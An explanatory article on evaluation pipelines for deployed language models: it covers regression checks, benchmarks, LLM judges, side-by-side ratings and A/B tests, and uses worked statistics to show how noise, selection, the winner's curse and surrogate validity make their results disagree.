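# Benchmarks, side-by-side ratings and A/B tests of deployed language models, and why their results can disagree

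## The stages of an evaluation pipeline and what each measures

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. Assistants such as ChatGPT and coding tools such as GitHub Copilot run on these models, and their makers change them often. For example, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while it was ChatGPT's main model. Before each release, a team chooses among candidates, which are versions of the model or the system around it that might replace the current one.

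A team usually chooses between an existing model and a candidate replacement in several stages. It starts with offline evaluations, which use stored or simulated inputs, so no user interacts with the candidate. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The next stage is side-by-side ratings, in which a person chooses between two models' answers to the same prompt or conversation. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Finally, the team runs an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares their behaviour.

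The results of these stages often disagree. A candidate can score higher on a benchmark but do worse with raters, or please raters but leave users worse off. Some of this disagreement is due to chance, and the rest arises because the stages measure different things.

### Why a team cannot test every candidate on users

A training run saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, and each one is a candidate for release. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month for one Copilot feature, and *SAGE* (2026), a paper on evaluating search systems, describes screening up to hundreds before any live test.

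An A/B test can compare only a few candidates. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, measuring user engagement takes seven days, teams compete for limited slots, and a typical experiment settles only a handful of the comparisons they want. Testing 200 checkpoints, with four per experiment and one experiment at a time, would take 50 weeks. Running tests in parallel on the same users helps only when the changes affect separate parts of a product, so it doesn't help with candidates for the same model.

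Users are also scarce. Suppose 60% of users finish the task they came for, and the team wants to detect a change of half a percentage point. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change of that size, the standard calculation gives about 150,000 users in each group. Testing two hundred candidates would take some 30 million users, many of whom would get a product no better than the one they had. Schultzberg and Ottens (2024), in *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems*, cite large technology companies where only 10 to 20% of ideas succeed. Teams therefore use a funnel. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes one in which offline estimates narrow the pool and the few remaining candidates go on to a live experiment.

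### From regression checks to monitoring

The pipeline starts with a regression check, a short list of cases that a release must not get wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. The Copilot team screens its checkpoints on 19, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). A set this small can be run on every checkpoint and after every code change. Ordinary software can do much of the scoring by comparing strings, running unit tests, or checking whether a flight booking exists in a database. The pass rate should be near 100%, so a drop signals that something broke. One pass proves little because a model's output varies from run to run. A candidate that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will pass three trials in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. The check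 catches old faults that have come back, but not faults that nobody has seen before.

Larger benchmarks come next, with hundreds or thousands of tasks in mathematics, coding or the product's own line of work. They catch broad losses of ability, such as a model that has become friendlier but worse at arithmetic. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists between $0.31 and $180 for one run of a benchmark of simulated airline customer service, depending on the model and its setup, and about $9,500 for one that asks a model to replicate 20 research papers. A comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks that costs $40,000 to run once would cost about $320,000 to run eight times. Teams therefore often run coarse evaluations first and finer ones later. For plain question sets, a small sample can be enough: 100 well-chosen questions can stand in for the 14,000 in MMLU, a general-knowledge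 benchmark, with about 2% error. For agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools, known methods cut the cost only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

When there is no answer key, teams often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, usually against written criteria. Judges are quick. *SAGE* describes a team that replayed real queries through its candidates, scored the results with a judge, and cut its selection cycle from two weeks to three days. The team also caught a 16% fall in a quality measure on one class of queries before any user saw it. But a judge can be wrong, like any other model. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* advises teams to treat a judge's verdict as another model prediction and to send unclear or high-stakes cases to people.

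Fixed scoring rules can also produce wrong scores. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected 96.12 because the answer key listed 96.124991. With repairs and a less restrictive setup around the model, the score was 95%.

People then test a small set of candidates. Employees use the models in their daily work, a practice called dogfooding, and experts probe them by hand. OpenAI's staff call these sessions "vibe checks" and use them to notice what automated tests and A/B tests might miss (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Side-by-side ratings quantify the same kind of judgement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on building conversational models for engagement, uses them to compare each new version with its predecessor before release, when the new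 version has no live data yet.

Good figures for the cost of rating are hard to find. A blog post, tianpan.co's *The Hidden Ops Org Behind Your Evals* (2026), puts the pace at roughly 250 comparisons in an eight-hour shift, or just under two minutes each. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a piece of investor research, reports that AI labs pay doctors, lawyers and PhDs $60 to $200 an hour to grade model outputs. At that pace and those rates, each comparison would cost about $2 to $6, and a thousand would take four rater-days. Experts on hard questions surely work more slowly, so the true price is probably higher. Collecting fewer judgements saves money, but *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that an inconclusive result often means too few judgements rather than two equally good models.

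One or a few candidates then go on to an A/B test, which runs for at least a week if the team wants the average to cover every day of the week, and often for two. Nobody grades the outputs; software records what users do, such as whether they accept a suggestion, finish a task or return on another day. Because the team assigns users to versions at random, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so any difference in outcome beyond sampling noise is due to the candidate. The test can reveal effects on behaviour that no offline test predicted. It also covers guardrail metrics, such as response time, which the team does not aim to improve but must not let worsen. The test takes up traffic and calendar time, and some users have a worse product while it runs.

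Teams monitor the winning version as it goes into general use. Some begin with a canary, which *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes as sending the new version a small share of live traffic, for instance 10%, scoring its answers automatically, and switching back if the scores fall. After that, teams rely on logs and complaints. Monitoring catches rare failures and shifts in what people ask for, but only after they have affected users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that it soon withdrew. It watched early use for two days before acting, and fully restoring the old version took about another 24 hours.

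### Three quantities

Benchmarks, side-by-side ratings and A/B tests each boil down to a number.

- **Benchmark difference:** B = (1/n) Σ [s_new(t) − s_old(t)], where t runs over n fixed tasks and s is the score on a task.
- **Win probability:** W = P(a rater prefers the new answer to the old one), with a tie counted as half. Equal models give W = 0.5.
- **Live difference:** L = mean of Y among users of the new version − mean of Y among users of the old version, where Y is some outcome for a user, such as finishing a task.

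B is the change a candidate causes in an offline score (an offline effect), and L is the change it causes in a live user metric (an online effect).

| | B | W | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | the same stored tasks for both versions | the same prompt or conversation for both versions | whatever each user brings |
| Scorer | code or an LLM judge | a person who sees both answers | no grader, only a record of behaviour |
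| Time span | one answer, or one run of a task | a minute or two of reading | days or weeks |
| Unit of analysis | a task | a pair of answers | a user |

The inputs at each stage differ more than the table shows. A benchmark gives both versions of a model the same questions. In live use, a person's second message depends on the first answer, so a new model changes the questions as well as the replies. A side-by-side rater can also compare the two versions' answers, which a user cannot do.

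The scales also cannot be converted into one another. W measures how often the new answer wins but not by how much, so a candidate can win most comparisons and still be less useful on average, even if raters judge every pair correctly. For example, if the new answer is one unit more useful on 55% of prompts and two units less useful on the other 45%, these raters would produce a W of 0.55, but average usefulness would fall by 0.35 units.

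A team also cannot learn from one launch whether B predicts L. Mårten Schultzberg (2026) points out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that the unit of analysis for this question is the product change, and that answering it takes many past changes whose effects on both B and L were measured.

### An invented example

A hypothetical company has an assistant that helps people fill in government forms. The current version answers in about 80 words, while a candidate version uses 200, with more explanation and reassurance. All the numbers here are made up.

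The benchmark has 500 questions about forms, and code compares each final answer with a key. Both versions get 410 right, so B = 0. In 1,000 side-by-side comparisons, raters choose the new version 560 times, so W = 0.56. The company then runs an A/B test with 200,000 users in each group. Within a day, 61.0% of users with the old version submit a form, compared with 60.2% of those with the new version, so L = −0.8 percentage points. This difference is about five times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

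All three results can be correct because each stage measures something different. The benchmark compares answers with a key, so length and warmth don't affect the score. In the side-by-side ratings, raters who have no form to submit read two correct answers and choose the fuller, kinder one. In the A/B test, users have the form open on a phone and need the next step, which is now in the third paragraph, and some of them give up.

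The live result shows the size of the loss but not the reason, so the company still has to read conversations or test a candidate that keeps the tone but gives shorter answers. The result also depends on the choice of Y. If the company had measured engagement (how often and how much people use the product) as minutes spent with the assistant, L might well have been positive, because 200 words take longer to read than 80.

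### Verification and validation

Schultzberg and Ottens, who work on search at Spotify, would say that the invented candidate passed verification but failed validation. They take the terms from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1984 distinguished building the product right from building the right product. Verification means checking whether a change affected the product as the team intended, in this case by making the answers longer and warmer while keeping them correct. Validation means checking whether users benefit as the team predicted.

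Their case for the funnel rests on a second distinction, between necessary and sufficient criteria. Every successful change meets a necessary criterion, though some failures do too, while meeting a sufficient criterion is enough to establish success. Since most ideas fail, a team gains the most speed by discarding failures early, and evidence that an idea has failed is usually much easier to get than evidence that it has succeeded. In their example, a team can reject a search engine for music and podcasts without an A/B test if it returns only music for every query.

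Verification suits the offline stages because it needs no assumption about how people will react. The team replays stored queries through both versions and measures how many results changed and by how much. A change meant to help long queries fails at this stage if it mostly alters the results of short ones.

Offline validation is less reliable. Past clicks reveal little about results that the old system never showed, and hired judges may not share the intent of the person who typed the query. Schultzberg and Ottens therefore treat offline validation mainly as a further set of necessary criteria, and a successful A/B test as the usual sufficient one. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) takes a similar position on tests that replace users with language models. It argues that such a test gives the right answer "only by assumption", and that nobody can check the assumption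 for a truly novel change, where a substitute for users would be most useful.

Passing an offline test is a necessary condition, however, only if the test never fails a good candidate, and tests sometimes do. A rule requiring 50% on CORE-Bench would have rejected a model that scored 95% once the test was repaired. Schultzberg and Ottens advise checking that the production version passes a criterion before adding that criterion to the funnel. This guards against plainly broken tests but does little to guard against tests that miss a new kind of improvement.

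LLM judges can also be hard to classify as verification or validation. Schultzberg and Ottens list judgements by language models under offline validation, whereas Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, which builds on their paper, assigns them to verification and leaves open that they may one day serve as validation. The classification depends largely on what the judge is asked. Checking whether an answer cites the right form is verification. If the judge instead picks the answer users would like better, it is predicting their preferences, and only users can confirm that prediction.

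Current guidance from GitHub applies the same logic under other names. Its example is a system that filters false alarms about leaked passwords and keys, with fewer false alarms as the primary outcome. Recall, the share of real secrets that the system still flags, served as a safety constraint, which is equivalent to a necessary criterion. A candidate whose recall fell below the limit could not advance, however much it improved on other measures. The team cut false alarms by 95% on its offline data and took this as grounds for starting an online experiment, not as proof of how the system would behave in production.

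Anthropic describes the process more loosely, comparing the methods to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. It puts automated tests first. It recommends A/B tests for significant changes once a product has enough traffic, and formal human studies mainly for calibrating LLM judges and evaluating subjective outputs. Under that advice, a small product may never reach A/B testing, the step that Schultzberg and Ottens count as sufficient, so its team has to rely on offline tests, user feedback and monitoring. Adding a method helps only if it catches problems that the others miss. For the company with the government forms, a second benchmark scored against the same kind of answer key would also have produced a tie.

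## How noise and selection make the stages disagree

In the invented example, users did worse with a version that raters preferred, because raters and users needed different things from an answer. Stages can also disagree even when their true results are closely related. Every benchmark score, win rate and live difference is an estimate from a limited sample, and only the candidates that do well in one stage move on to the next. This noise and selection both weaken the agreement a team observes, sometimes enough to make a good offline test look worthless.

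### How precise each stage is

The standard error of an estimate is the typical distance between it and the value that an unlimited sample would give. For a share p of n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this formula to benchmarks by treating their questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible ones. A model that gets 80% of 500 questions right has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. A win rate near 50% from 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

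Both figures are too small if the items come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled when the calculation accounted for the grouping. A thousand comparisons from 20 raters, each with stable preferences, would have the same problem.

Live tests need much larger samples because the effects are small. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives a common rule of thumb that each group needs n = 16σ²/δ² users, where δ is the smallest change the team wants to detect and σ² is the variance of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 2 accounts for noise in both groups, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of catching a real change. Suppose 20% of users finish a task and the team wants to detect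 a 1% relative rise, from 20.0% to 20.2%. Then n = 16 × 0.16/0.002², or 640,000 users per group. Detecting a rise half as large would take four times as many users.

Offline tests can use far fewer items, partly because both versions answer the same questions. Questions that both versions get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference between their scores, so only the questions on which they differ add noise. Suppose two versions each score about 80% on 500 questions and differ on 8% of them. The standard error of the difference is about √(0.08/500), or 1.3 points. If each version had answered a separate set of 500, it would be 2.5 points. To detect a 3-point difference with the usual error rates, the team would need about 700 shared questions, or 2,800 for each version if the sets were separate. Miller works through a similar case with less closely matched models, finds that it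 needs 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

A model's answers also vary from run to run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this "prediction noise" and uses "data noise" for the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. Running each question several times and averaging reduces prediction noise but not data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each scored about 50% would need an 11-point gap to count as significantly different without pairing or averaging. With both, 2 to 4 points would be enough. Wang also compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Without pairing, the difference could not be distinguished from noise. With pairing, it was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints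 raised it to 3.5. Averaging requires more model runs, which are expensive when each task takes an agent many steps.

Side-by-side ratings are already paired, since one person sees both answers. In an A/B test, each user gets only one version in a given week, so the results can't be paired this way.

A candidate that is better on both measures can therefore produce conflicting results. Suppose a candidate truly raises benchmark accuracy by 1 point and task completion by 0.2 points. On the paired 500-question benchmark, it will appear to lower accuracy about 21% of the time. In a live test with 100,000 users per group, it will appear to lower completion about 13% of the time. If the errors are independent, the two stages will give opposite results in about 29% of cases.

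### How noise hides a strong link

A team can check whether its offline tests predict live results by correlating the offline and online effects of past launches. Measurement error in both sets of effects makes the correlation look weaker than it is, which statisticians call attenuation.

Let S be a change's true offline effect and Y its true online effect. The team observes S + e and Y + f, where e and f are errors. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects and to each other, they add to the variance of each column but leave the covariance alone:

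observed r² = Cov(S, Y)² / [(Var S + Var e) × (Var Y + Var f)]

Dividing the top and bottom by Var S × Var Y gives

observed r² = true R² × [Var S / (Var S + Var e)] × [Var Y / (Var Y + Var f)]

Each fraction in square brackets is a reliability, the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences between changes.

Schultzberg illustrates this with an imaginary customer-support agent. Its offline score is the share of sampled replies that an LLM judge considers correct resolutions under company policy. Its live metric is the share of problems it resolves without handing over to a person and without the customer coming back within seven days. All effects are in percentage points.

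| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Past changes in the launch log | n | 200 |
| Mean of the true offline effects | μ_S | 0.5 |
| Variance of the true offline effects | Ω_SS | 4 (standard deviation 2) |
| Mean of the true online effects | μ_Y | 0.05 |
| Variance of the true online effects | Ω_YY | 0.09 (standard deviation 0.3) |
| True squared correlation between them | R² | 0.6 |
| Standard error of one measured offline effect | σ_S | 1 |
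| Standard error of one measured online effect | σ_Y | 0.3 |

With a positive correlation, these values imply a covariance Ω_SY of about 0.465. The offline reliability is 4/(4 + 1²) = 0.8, and the online reliability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.3²) = 0.5. The squared correlation in the launch log is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that ignored the noise would conclude that its offline test explains 24% of the variation in live results, when the true figure is 60%. Schultzberg, in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, a blog post about the same work, points out that this matters even when a team is only starting to ask whether offline tests might be good enough.

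More precise measurements would raise the observed figure of 0.24, whereas a longer log would only let us estimate that figure more exactly. In this example, enlarging the live tests helps most. Doubling the users in each test would raise the figure to 0.32, while doubling the benchmark questions would raise it only to about 0.27.

The easier remedy is to subtract the noise variance. In the example, subtracting the squared standard errors, 1 and 0.09, from the observed variances, 5 and 0.18, gives the true variances, 4 and 0.09, and a corrected squared correlation of 0.6. This correction works well on average but can be well off for a single log. In simulations with 200 changes, a true value of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measures, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average. The corrected estimate was too high by 0.03 on average, with a typical error of 0.17.

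The correction also needs accurate standard errors. When Schultzberg had the simulated team understate them by 20%, the corrected estimate was 0.34 instead of 0.6. Correlated errors are more dangerous because they inflate the estimate. They can arise if a team scores the same user sessions that its live experiment measures. A correlation of 0.3 between the two errors produced an estimate of 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 produced 0.98.

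With a short log, even an uncorrected correlation is very uncertain. In the support-agent example, the observed correlation is 0.49, the square root of 0.24. If it came from ten launches, its 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.86. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, none of the offline-online correlations shown was significant after the team adjusted the threshold for the number of pairs it tested.

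### Correlation among the survivors

Candidates usually reach a live test because they did well offline, so a launch log usually leaves out the weaker ones and holds only a narrow band of high offline scores. This narrowing, known as range restriction, weakens the correlation between offline scores and live results even if every measurement is perfect.

To see by how much, rescale offline and live results so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all candidates, and let their correlation be ρ. If the relationship is a straight line, then

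live result = ρ × offline result + remainder

where the remainder has variance 1 − ρ². Filtering on the offline result changes neither the slope nor the remainder. It only reduces the standard deviation of the offline results, from 1 to some smaller number u. The correlation among the survivors is then

ρu / √(ρ²u² + 1 − ρ²)

If a filter keeps the top 10% of candidates and offline results follow a bell curve, the survivors all lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation among them is only 0.41 times the full pool's. With a true correlation of 0.7 across all candidates, the formula gives 0.37 among the survivors. Offline results then explain 14% of the variation in live results among the survivors, compared with 49% among all candidates. If the live test also has as much noise as signal across the full pool, as in the support-agent example, the observed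 correlation among the survivors drops to 0.23.

The offline test in this case worked well. The finalists would be, on average, 1.2 standard deviations better in live use than the whole pool. A weak correlation among finalists is little evidence about whether the test that chose them works, but a team that looked only at the finalists could easily decide that the test was useless and drop it. The next batch would then be much worse.

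Range restriction can make an offline test look too weak, but it can also break the correction for noise and make the test look much too good. Schultzberg gives a case in which the true effects have a variance of 1, the measurement errors have a variance of 0.5, R² is 0.6, and the log includes only changes with an above-average offline result. This filter cuts the observed offline variance from 1.5 to about 0.55. Subtracting 0.5 for noise leaves almost nothing, and dividing by that small remainder gives an impossible squared correlation above 1. The procedure then caps the result at 1, so the team sees a perfect correlation.

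If the team knows exactly which rule filtered the log, it can build the rule into the statistical model and recover the original relationship. This requires no extra experiments, but it does require a record of the rule, and informal rules such as "this one looked promising" leave no record. The result also depends on the assumed bell curve, because the log has no data from below the cut-off.

### The winner's curse

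Selection distorts the correlation and also inflates the winning score, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good checkpoints, whose scores differ only by chance, and picks the highest scorer. The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen checkpoint will look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is.

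How much the winner's score is inflated depends on how much luck the candidates share. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) separate errors shared by all candidates, such as those from a test that happens to contain easy questions, from errors specific to each candidate. Only the second kind affects which candidate comes first. For checkpoints that score 80% on 500 questions, fully independent errors would inflate the winner's score by 3.3 points. If each pair of checkpoints differs on 8% of the questions, the inflation is about 1.7 points. This inflation disappears when the winner is tested on new questions or judged by raters, so the second stage seems to contradict the first.

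In practice, candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. The expected real share equals the reliability from the attenuation formula. With the support agent's offline reliability of 0.8, the best of 16 changes would score about 4.0 points above the average change, and about 3.2 of those points would be real.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top scores on public leaderboards are inflated. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from a benchmark, ranked the models again on each set, and recorded how far each set's winner scored above its own result on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess to the size of the full benchmark to estimate the inflation. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during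 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The test could not reliably separate the 13 entries in the leading group.

Xu and colleagues checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. A larger benchmark would also help, but halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. The method corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for models trained on the questions or developers who submit many versions and report the best. Xu and colleagues also warn that it can overcorrect when true differences between models are about as large as the noise.

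Reusing one small test many times makes the problem worse. Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A team that tunes prompts for weeks against the same few dozen cases is doing much the same thing by hand.

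Selection also inflates the results of live tests, because companies often use one experiment both to decide on a launch and to report its benefit. If a change truly raises completion from 20.0% to 20.1%, a test with 640,000 users per group has only about a 29% chance of showing a statistically significant gain. The tests that did show one would report an average rise of 0.18 points, nearly twice the true rise. A benchmark that had correctly predicted 0.1 points would then appear to have underestimated the change.

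The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one sample and estimate its performance on another. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Fresh questions cost money, and setting aside half of an existing benchmark makes the choice itself noisier. Live tests can be repeated with new users, but *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) calls this "prohibitively expensive" on a large scale. The paper instead proposes shrinkage, which pulls each winning estimate towards what past experiments predict. This needs no new users, but it relies on past experiments being a fair guide to new ones, and it may shrink the estimate for a real breakthrough along with those for lucky results.

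Correcting the estimate does not necessarily improve the choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the overestimate of the chosen option from regret, which is how much worse that option is than the best one available. With 20 equally good checkpoints, the overestimate could be several points, but the regret is zero because no other choice would have been better. Similarly, Hu and Tang found in practice that stricter rules for accepting a new instruction did not beat keeping whichever one scored higher, over whole runs. Fresh samples matter most when a team needs to know the size of the gain, for instance to decide whether it justifies a slower or more expensive model, or to test how well one stage predicts the next.

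### Why agreement does not chain

A benchmark may not agree with live results even if it agrees fairly well with side-by-side ratings and those ratings agree fairly well with live results. If both of those correlations are 0.6, the correlation between the benchmark and live results can be anything from −0.28 to 1.

The reason is that a correlation of 0.6 leaves a lot of room. Put all three measures on a common scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The benchmark result then equals 0.6 × the rating plus 0.8 × a leftover part, U, that has nothing to do with the rating. The live result equals 0.6 × the rating plus 0.8 × its own leftover part, V. Multiplying out gives

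correlation of benchmark and live results = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 × correlation of U and V

We can't tell from the ratings how U and V are related. The answer could be anywhere from 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, if they move in exactly opposite directions, to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, if they move exactly together. *when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves the general rule that if two of the correlations among three variables are a and b, the third lies within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of ab. *Generating Correlation Matrices Based on the Boundaries of Their Coefficients* (Numpacharoen and Atsawarungruangkit, 2012) gives a way to compute such limits for larger sets of variables.

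A negative value would need an unlucky but plausible combination of effects. Suppose a model spends a long time checking its work. The checking raises its benchmark score, raters who read only finished answers don't notice it, and live users leave because the reply takes a minute to arrive. The same trait then raises U and lowers V.

If nothing is known about the leftover parts, the best guess for the correlation between the first and last stages is the product, 0.36. This is exact if the ratings capture everything that the benchmark and live results have in common. When both links are equally strong, the correlation is guaranteed to be positive only if each link exceeds about 0.71. Few teams can expect links that strong, because noise and filtering weaken the measured correlations. The limit of −0.28 holds only if both correlations describe the same set of candidates, so the formula does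 not apply if one comes from 200 checkpoints and the other from the 20 that reached live tests.

### Sending some rejected candidates onward

To learn directly how a benchmark relates to live results, a team can measure both on candidates across the whole range, including some that the benchmark would have ruled out. Schultzberg recommends random live tests of changes that a team would otherwise ship, or if necessary reject, on offline evidence alone. In a funnel, this means picking a few rejected candidates at random and testing them alongside those that passed.

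Suppose 20 of 200 candidates pass the offline stage, and the team adds 10 of the other 180 at random to the next stage. Each of the 10 stands for 18 rejected candidates, so the team gives it 18 times the weight of a survivor when estimating the correlation for the full pool. Because the draw is random, the team doesn't need to work out why the filter rejected each candidate. The low scorers are also especially informative, because a straight line is easier to fit when the points are far apart, and the survivors' offline scores are all close together at the high end.

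The main drawback of testing rejects is that it uses up live-test capacity. With four candidates in each week-long experiment, 20 candidates take five weeks and 30 take almost eight. Users would also be worse off, because a randomly chosen reject would do about 0.4 points worse than the average survivor, given the true correlation of 0.7 from before and online effects with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With only 10 rejects, each weighted so heavily, one odd result can change the estimate a lot, so a team would probably have to pool several rounds of testing before relying on it.

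Some rejected candidates, such as a version that gives dangerous medical advice, should never reach users. A team can leave these out of the draw, but the correlation it finds will then apply only to candidates that pass the same safety checks.

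## When an offline gain can justify skipping the live test

A team that has allowed for noise and selection still has to decide whether an offline gain is large enough to release a candidate without an A/B test. Medical researchers have a similar problem because counting deaths in a cancer trial can take many years. They often measure something that happens sooner, such as a change in tumour size. A measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest is called a surrogate. Schultzberg applies the theory of surrogates to language models, with the offline score as the surrogate and the live user metric as the outcome.

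### Four meanings of a valid offline test

Someone who calls an offline test valid could be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreement | an LLM judge grades outputs as people do | judge and human grades for the same outputs |
| Model ranking | a benchmark ranks different models as people do | benchmark scores and human preferences for many models |
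| Prentice's criterion | within one experiment, the version affects the outcome only through the surrogate | surrogate and outcome for each user |
| Trial-level surrogacy | offline effects predict online effects across comparable changes | both effects for many past changes |

Teams usually check judge agreement or model rankings, but a release decision depends on trial-level surrogacy, because the team knows the candidate's offline effect and wants to predict its online effect. An LLM judge could agree with people about every reply from a support agent, yet replies that score better might not make customers any more likely to solve their problem. This could happen, for instance, if the new replies follow company policy better but are harder to understand.

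The statistician Ross Prentice proposed Prentice's criterion for clinical trials in 1989. It holds if, once we know a person's surrogate value, also knowing their treatment doesn't improve our prediction of the outcome. Offline evaluations rarely allow this check because each offline score is for a stored task, while each live outcome is for a user.

### How the two kinds of surrogacy come apart

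A small example adapted from Schultzberg's proof shows that Prentice's criterion can hold in every experiment while trial-level surrogacy fails completely. Suppose a team makes four changes to a support assistant and runs an A/B test of each. In each test, the team measures how detailed the answers each user received were and how satisfied the user was, both on arbitrary scales.

| Change | Effect on detail | Satisfaction gained per unit of detail | Effect on satisfaction |
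|---|---|---|---|
| Refund answers | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Password answers | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Billing answers | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Delivery answers | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Each change affects satisfaction only through detail, so Prentice's criterion holds in all four tests. But of the two changes that raise detail by 1 unit, one raises satisfaction and the other lowers it, and the same is true of the two that raise detail by 2 units. A team that knew only a change's effect on detail would still face even odds of lowering satisfaction.

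Conversely, a surrogate can fail Prentice's criterion even when the effect on it perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome. Suppose each change raises the surrogate and the outcome by the same average amount, and each user's two measurements have independent noise. Suppose also that the old version averages 0 on both measures and the new version averages 1. A user of the old version whose surrogate value is 1 got there through noise alone and has an expected outcome of 0. A user of the new version with the same surrogate value has an expected outcome of 1. The expected outcome still depends on the version once we know the surrogate, so the criterion fails.

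One surrogate measure in breast cancer research helps predict how patients will do, but is a poor guide to how treatments will compare. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients who had drug treatment before surgery. Patients with no detectable cancer left in the tissue at surgery had 0.44 times the rate of later relapse, progression or death of the other patients. Yet a treatment's effect on whether cancer remained at surgery explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later outcomes (95% interval 0 to 25%). Some researchers had argued that the link among patients was enough, although it is weaker evidence than Prentice's criterion would be. The two results differ probably because patients with milder disease do well on both measures whichever drug they take. Similarly, users who write clear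 requests may get better answers and finish more tasks with any version of an assistant.

The worst case is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but still does harm. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drug against irregular heartbeats. Regulators approved the drug because it reduced these heartbeats, and people who had more of them died of heart problems more often. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased cardiac deaths. The paradox can arise if a treatment has a second, harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate, if some other factor drives both the surrogate and the outcome, or if the treatment improves the surrogate in some people and the outcome in others.

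A single surrogate may miss part of an effect, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes to predict a later one and use the prediction as the surrogate. In a test on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, employment in the first six quarters gave an estimate close to the programme's measured effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. The method requires that the treatment and control groups are comparable, that the early outcomes jointly meet Prentice's criterion, and that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the older data as in the new experiment.

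*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) applied the idea to 200 A/B tests at Netflix and concluded that faster testing was probably worth the loss in reliability. A team could combine several offline scores in the same way. But the training programme and Netflix studies both used people's earlier behaviour to predict their later behaviour, so they still required running the experiment. An offline test has to predict behaviour before any user has seen the change.

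### The ship, test or kill rule

Schultzberg's rule starts with α, the risk a team is willing to take. For a new candidate, x is the measured offline effect and Y is the true online effect.

- **Ship** if P(Y ≤ 0, given x) is at most α.
- **Kill** if P(Y > 0, given x) is at most α.
- **Run the A/B test** in every other case.

With α = 10%, the team ships without a live test only if at most one in ten changes with that offline result would fail to help users.

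These probabilities have a simple form if the true effects and the offline measurement error all follow bell curves. In the symbols of the support-agent example, with μ for means and Ω for variances and the covariance, the variance of measured offline effects is A = Ω_SS + σ_S². Given x, the true online effect follows a bell curve with

mean m(x) = μ_Y + (Ω_SY / A) × (x − μ_S)

variance v = Ω_YY − Ω_SY² / A

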